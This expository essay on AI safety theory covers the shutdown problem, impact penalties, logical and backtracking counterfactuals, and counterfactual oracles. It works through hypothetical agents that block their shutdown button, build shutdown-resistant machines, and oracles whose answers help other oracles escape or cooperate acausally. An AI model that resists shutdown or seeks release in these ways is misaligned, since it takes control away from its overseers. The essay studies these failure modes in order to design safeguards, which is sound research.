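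Thornley, a philosopher, proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers; an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference; and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the button. In 2025 he proposed removing the preference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls the condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. The agent can prefer one history to another only if both last equally long before shutdown.

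Thornley showed that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each run length is. Suppose a run that ends early is worth 4 and a long run is worth 10. The long run has probability 0.7. The agent can block the button, which raises this probability to 0.99 but lowers the value of either run by 1. For an ordinary agent, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and blocking it is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 3 = 8.94, so it blocks the button. An agent that gives both lengths equal weight whatever it does values leaving the button alone at 7 and blocking it at 6, so it leaves the button alone.

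This agent doesn't have to imagine a button that stays up when people push it, but its designer has to give up some useful foresight. Suppose shutdown tonight has probability 0.99, and the agent can do a job worth 8 today or one worth 20 tomorrow. If it gives shutdown and no shutdown equal weight, it values the jobs at 8 and 10 and starts the long one, whose true expected value is 0.2. It disregards evidence that its run is about to end, as in the example of the engineer walking to the switch.

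Conditioning is also a problem here if the agent evaluates each run length by a conditional expectation, because it could arrange to be shut down early whenever the coin lands tails, so that all its long runs contain heads. The equal weights don't prevent this, just as the fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25 didn't help with the asteroid. To rule this out, designers must specify that the agent's luck stays the same when the run length changes, which again requires a causal assumption.

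*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects that agents tend to develop preferences where they previously had gaps. An agent with such gaps can be modeled as two subagents, one that cares about runs in which the button is pressed and one that cares about runs in which it is not. Both could gain by agreeing to cause a press when it would be especially valuable to the first and to prevent one when that would be especially valuable to the second. The combined agent would then have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's conditions are meant to rule out giving anything up to cause such shifts, so the dispute is about whether a capable agent would keep to those conditions.

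Early experimental results are encouraging but come from very simple settings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where the agent could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The reward shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can at each length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for showing no tendency towards longer or shorter games.

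An agent that is neutral about how long it runs before shutdown won't necessarily help people shut it down. It has no reason to repair a broken button, and it might build other machines that resist shutdown if that served its task. Copies of itself would also be neutral, and it wouldn't use extra resources to build resistant machines in secret, so people would have a better chance of noticing them.

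## When the thing supposed different is the agent's own decision

An off-switch design supposes something false about whether people press a button, but they could have either pressed it or left it alone. An impact penalty supposes that the agent did nothing, which may be impossible as well as false if the agent is a fixed program. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares such a program to a sum. Given the same inputs, the program can't return a different value, just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal anything other than 7336.

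*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a forum post, describes a robot that learns its source code, A, and then chooses action X over action Y. Later it runs A on the observations it had when it chose, and A returns X. To say that it could have chosen Y, the robot has to describe a world where A returned Y for those observations, and that world contradicts itself. A logical counterfactual is a supposition that a fixed computation returns a value it does not return. It is one type of counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible.

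### What the theories do with an impossible antecedent

On Lewis's theory every counterpossible is true, because its antecedent is true in no possible world and so no world can be a counterexample. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, quotes Lewis's summary, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Suppose a controller's program returned "draw power" and a blackout followed. On Lewis's theory, it is true both that there would have been a blackout if the program had returned "do nothing" and that there would not have been one. As with tied worlds, the baseline depends on which sentence the programmer tests.

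Defenders of Lewis's view have to explain why such claims seem informative. Kocurek reports Timothy Williamson's explanation that people habitually treat "there would have been a blackout" and "there would have been no blackout" as incompatible. This habit is reliable only when the antecedent is possible. Even if this explanation is right about people, it doesn't determine the value of an impact penalty.

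Other philosophers add impossible worlds to the ranking and look for the nearest world, possible or not, where the antecedent holds. This requires deciding which impossible worlds are nearer than others. For example, if the controller's program had returned "do nothing", would the subroutine that adds up the building's demand also have returned something different? If so, would every other program that uses the subroutine have gone wrong too?

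One proposed rule is that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. Kocurek describes a case against it, in which a graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim "if the program had printed this, arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. But the rule makes it true, because a hardware fault could make the computer print the word, and a world with such a fault would be nearer than any world where arithmetic is inconsistent. Under the same rule, "if the controller had done nothing" would mean "if the controller had broken down", so the baseline would include the repair crew.

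An intervention on the output wire avoids all this. It sets the signal to zero and leaves the program alone, and since a wire can carry any signal, the hypothetical world contains no contradiction. The inaction and stepwise baselines already work this way, because a simulator replaces the action without modelling how the agent came to choose it. But an intervention can set a variable to any value, while procedures and permissions limit what an agent could really have done, as Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield point out in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*. For example, a signal of zero is not an option for a controller whose contract forbids it to shut down the building's ventilation.

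### A thousand controllers on one grid

The intervention on the wire gives a definite answer, but it may answer the wrong question. Suppose a company installs a copy of the same controller in each of a thousand buildings. At six in the evening, all the copies receive the same inputs, and each draws 1 megawatt. The grid has only 500 megawatts to spare, so it blacks out.

If we set one copy's output to zero, the others still draw 999 megawatts and the blackout still happens. Each copy's impact is therefore zero, and so is the total, although the controllers together caused the blackout. If we suppose instead that the shared program returned zero, no copy draws any power and there is no blackout. Each copy is then responsible for the whole blackout, and adding up their penalties would count it a thousand times. The clause must also specify whether to charge the company once or divide the charge.

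The second answer depends on which controllers count as running the same program.

| Versions installed | Version supposed to return zero | Power still drawn (megawatts) | Blackout in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 1,000 copies | The only one | 0 | No |
| Two, with 600 and 400 copies | The first | 400 | No |
| Two, with 600 and 400 copies | The second | 600 | Yes |
| Three, with 334, 333 and 333 copies | Any one of them | 666 or 667 | Yes |

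A company could thus reduce its measured impact to zero by shipping three slightly different versions. If the versions all draw power for the same reasons, treating them as separate seems wrong. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over agents that resemble it, but they leave open how to work this out.

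### Changing the act or changing the function

Decision theorists disagree in the same way about how an agent should choose. In causal decision theory, the agent imagines intervening on its physical act and holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. It considers each possible output in turn, supposing that everything else that computes the function returns the same output.

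They illustrate the difference with an agent and her psychological twin, who reason identically and choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent holds her twin's choice fixed and defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. Functional agents cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000.

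An accurate prediction counts as another copy of the function. Suppose the grid's operator runs the controller's program at noon to decide how much reserve power to buy for the evening. Setting the output wire to zero leaves the noon run and the reserve unchanged, so the baseline includes power bought for demand that never occurs. Changing the function also changes the noon run, and therefore how much reserve the operator buys.

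Supposing a different output from a program doesn't change things that are merely correlated with that output. If another manufacturer's controllers also start at six because electricity gets cheaper then, they still start at six when we suppose that the first program returned zero. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast two calculators working out the same sum, whose answers have to agree, with two calculators that both happen to be pink.

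An agent with an impact penalty makes two suppositions about its own decision, one when it compares its actions and another when it computes the baseline. For example, say each controller can draw 0.5 or 1 megawatt and scores 1 point per megawatt. It loses 10 points if there is a blackout that would not happen in the baseline, where it draws nothing. It expects the other copies to draw 1 megawatt each unless its supposition changes what they draw.

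| What changes when it compares actions | What is zero in the baseline | Score for 0.5 | Score for 1 | It draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own act | Its own wire | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Its own act | The shared program's output | −9.5 | −9 | 1 |
| The shared function | Its own wire | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The shared function | The shared program's output | 0.5 | −9 | 0.5 |

Only the last combination prevents the blackout. If a designer corrects the baseline but leaves the agent reasoning causally, the same blackout happens, and the agent receives a penalty it thinks it can't avoid. Causal agents could also settle on 0.5 megawatts if each expected the others to, since drawing more would then overload the grid. But their decision rule gives them no reason to expect the others to draw that amount.

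Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the main drawback of their proposal is the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. Their formula performs an ordinary intervention on a variable for the function's output, so it needs a diagram of everything that depends on that variable. Experiments can help establish an ordinary causal diagram, but nobody has shown how to derive one that includes this kind of variable from observation. The diagram is easy to draw for a thousand identical controllers, but it is much harder to say which outputs should change together for two language models trained from the same base model.

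### When the agent reasons about its own code

A designer stands outside the program and so can treat it as a box with an output wire. Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they reason about, and illustrate the difficulty this causes with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows that it will take the $5, it can't condition on taking the $10, because that would mean dividing zero by zero.

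An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it tries to prove statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
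2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a theorem of Martin Löb, if the agent can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.

So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a long search allows the agent to find the proof. An agent that computed its own impact penalty this way might prove that the valley would flood if it did nothing. That would be true only because the agent was going to do something, but almost any action would look harmless against that baseline.

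Adding a little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice and leave it with a $1,000 hospital bill. If the agent conditions on its actions and takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, it values the $100 at −$900 and keeps taking the $1. A baseline learned from a controller's idle evenings has the same fault if the controller is idle only when it has broken down.

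Demski and Garrabrant also consider making the agent take every action occasionally, at random moments it can't predict. This supplies real data, but only about what happens when an action is unexpected. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook one random theft but would never hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

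The result for the controllers depends on how the designer randomizes them. If each copy independently stays off one evening in a hundred, about 990 still use power on a given evening, so one copy staying off will make no difference in the records. The designer could instead use one shared random draw to turn all the copies off together one evening in a hundred, and the lights will then be recorded as staying on during those evenings.

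*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had decided differently. An agent can still reason "if I do this, that follows" while it doesn't yet know what it will do. Such reasoning is of little use to an auditor, who has run the program and knows what it returned.

### Letting the causes of the decision differ

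The post's preferred approach is a form of backtracking, which avoids an impossible world by letting the past differ. If the robot had chosen Y, its programmers would have written source code B instead of A.

A commenter objects that a world where the agent decides differently may be very unlike ours. Suppose long experience has taught an agent that going left earns a reward of 10 and going right earns 5. A world where its code goes right despite that experience may be one where going right usually earns 100, so the agent could go right for a reward that doesn't exist in our world. The post's author replies that the alternative is stranger still, because a program built to find the best option would have to return the worse one.

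Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, used an example to set backtracking aside. Jim quarrelled with his friend Jack yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted that both lines of reasoning are right in a suitable context, but he thought people soon return to the first, which keeps the quarrel and supposes that Jim somehow overcomes his pride. He also needed this standard reading for his theory of causation, because without it present events could count as causes of past ones.

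von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, define the other reading formally. An intervention keeps the noise terms and changes an equation, whereas backtracking keeps the equations and changes the noise terms. Usually many different changes would make the antecedent true. The modeller therefore has to supply a probability distribution for the hypothetical noise given the actual noise, which normally favours small changes.

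Their example has the equations X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the noise terms U_X, U_Y and U_Z are 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| What changes | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention sets Y to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_Y changes | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_X changes | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking, U_X and U_Y change equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

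The chosen distribution sets the weight of each of the last three rows. If every noise term is drawn afresh, independently of its actual value, backtracking becomes ordinary conditioning, and Z averages 4.5 with the noise that von Kügelgen and colleagues assume.

The flood pump example shows how this would affect a reward. If there was a storm last night and the AI was on, an intervention that sets the AI to off makes damage certain. Under a backtracking rule that von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute to Lucas and Kemp, each noise term instead keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a fresh one. At s = 0 the probability of damage is 0.048, the same as under conditioning. As s approaches 1 it rises only to about 0.22, because the AI is more likely to be off on a dry night than through an operator lapse during a storm. Under this rule, the AI would lose most of the credit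 for protecting the town.

Backtracking can also fail to separate causes from effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that when X and Y always have the same value, the backtracking counterfactuals are identical whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else sets both. A penalty based on them could punish an AI for damage that merely had the same cause as its action.

This fault is useful in the case of the thousand controllers. *Causality Without Causal Models* describes Suzy and Billy both throwing rocks at a bottle, which Suzy's rock breaks. If neither of them throws in the nearest state where Billy doesn't, the bottle would have survived, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Similarly, if one controller had drawn nothing, perhaps the company would have installed a different program everywhere, and there would have been no blackout. Each copy then has an impact, and the supposed situation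 is possible.

But a fault in that one building would also explain why it drew nothing. Suppose such faults occur on one evening in a hundred, and the chance that the company would have installed a program that stays off is one in a thousand. Then, given that the building drew nothing, the probability that the company installed a different program everywhere is only about 0.09. A clause meant to cover the whole fleet should therefore name the cause, as in "if the company had installed a program that draws nothing". An ordinary intervention on the installation then gives the answer.

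Backtracking suits an accident inquiry, where investigators want to know what would have had to be different for the controller to hold back. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people backtracked more often when asked about the causes of a supposed event, while most did not when asked about its effects, which are what an impact penalty measures. Backtracking also fails when the equations rule out the antecedent. If a controller copies a price signal, no change to the noise can make it stay off while the signal is on, so "if it had stayed off at the same price" has no solution unless the model lets the program itself vary.

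### What one oracle's answer implies about the others

Correlated decisions can also undermine a counterfactual oracle whose answer has no causal route to its reward. A comment on *Oracle paper*, a forum post that presents the design, gives the argument. Let K be the set of answers that would help later oracles to go free, and let K* be the event that some earlier oracle gave one of them. If this oracle answers from K, other oracles that reason like it probably did the same, so

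P(K* | this oracle answers from K) > P(K*)

If K* has happened, an oracle that is already free may release this one just before it shuts down. An oracle that treats its own answer as evidence will assign a higher probability to release if it answers from K, even though answering that way doesn't cause the release.

Suppose the erasure probability is 0.01 and a scored answer earns 1 if it is honest and 0 if it comes from K. Release also earns 1. The oracle estimates the probability of release at 0.001 if it answers honestly and 0.05 if it answers from K. If it conditions on its answer, its expected reward is about 0.011 for an honest answer and 0.05 for one from K. If it intervenes on its answer, the probability of release is the same for both, and the expected reward is about 0.01 higher for the honest answer.

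In the same discussion, the post's author responds to a related worry by saying designers can limit the oracle's reward to a single round. That doesn't answer this argument, because the release would happen within that round. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues more generally that oracles with similar reasoning could cooperate through their answers without communicating. It adds that whether they do depends on their decision theories and incentives, and on the precautions around them.

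Training may not determine which kind of oracle it produces. Rubi and Johannes hope it will produce causal reasoning by default, but they point out that a capable oracle of the other kind would give the same answers in training and behave differently only when it had something to gain.

A commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* proposes fixing this with a logical counterfactual. Each oracle supposes that its algorithm returned an empty answer, looks through its model of the world for anything else that runs the same algorithm, and blanks that output too. If the two oracles that forecast one company's profit were copies of each other, both would forecast 6 instead of 10.4. The commenter compares this to running a simulation of the world and changing the result to 7 whenever anything in it computes the millionth digit of pi. Mathematics books in the simulation would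 print a 7 there, and their counts of sevens would be off by one. The commenter admits that defining what counts as a computation is hard, and suspects that two oracles of different types would still be dangerous together.

We can suppose that every oracle is silent without supposing anything logically impossible. A comment on Rubi and Johannes's post suggests supposing a law of nature that prevents anyone from reading an oracle's answer, which changes physics but not any program's output. Another option is to use a single random draw to decide whether to erase all the oracles' answers. On some rounds they really are all silenced, so nobody has to decide which oracles run the same algorithm.
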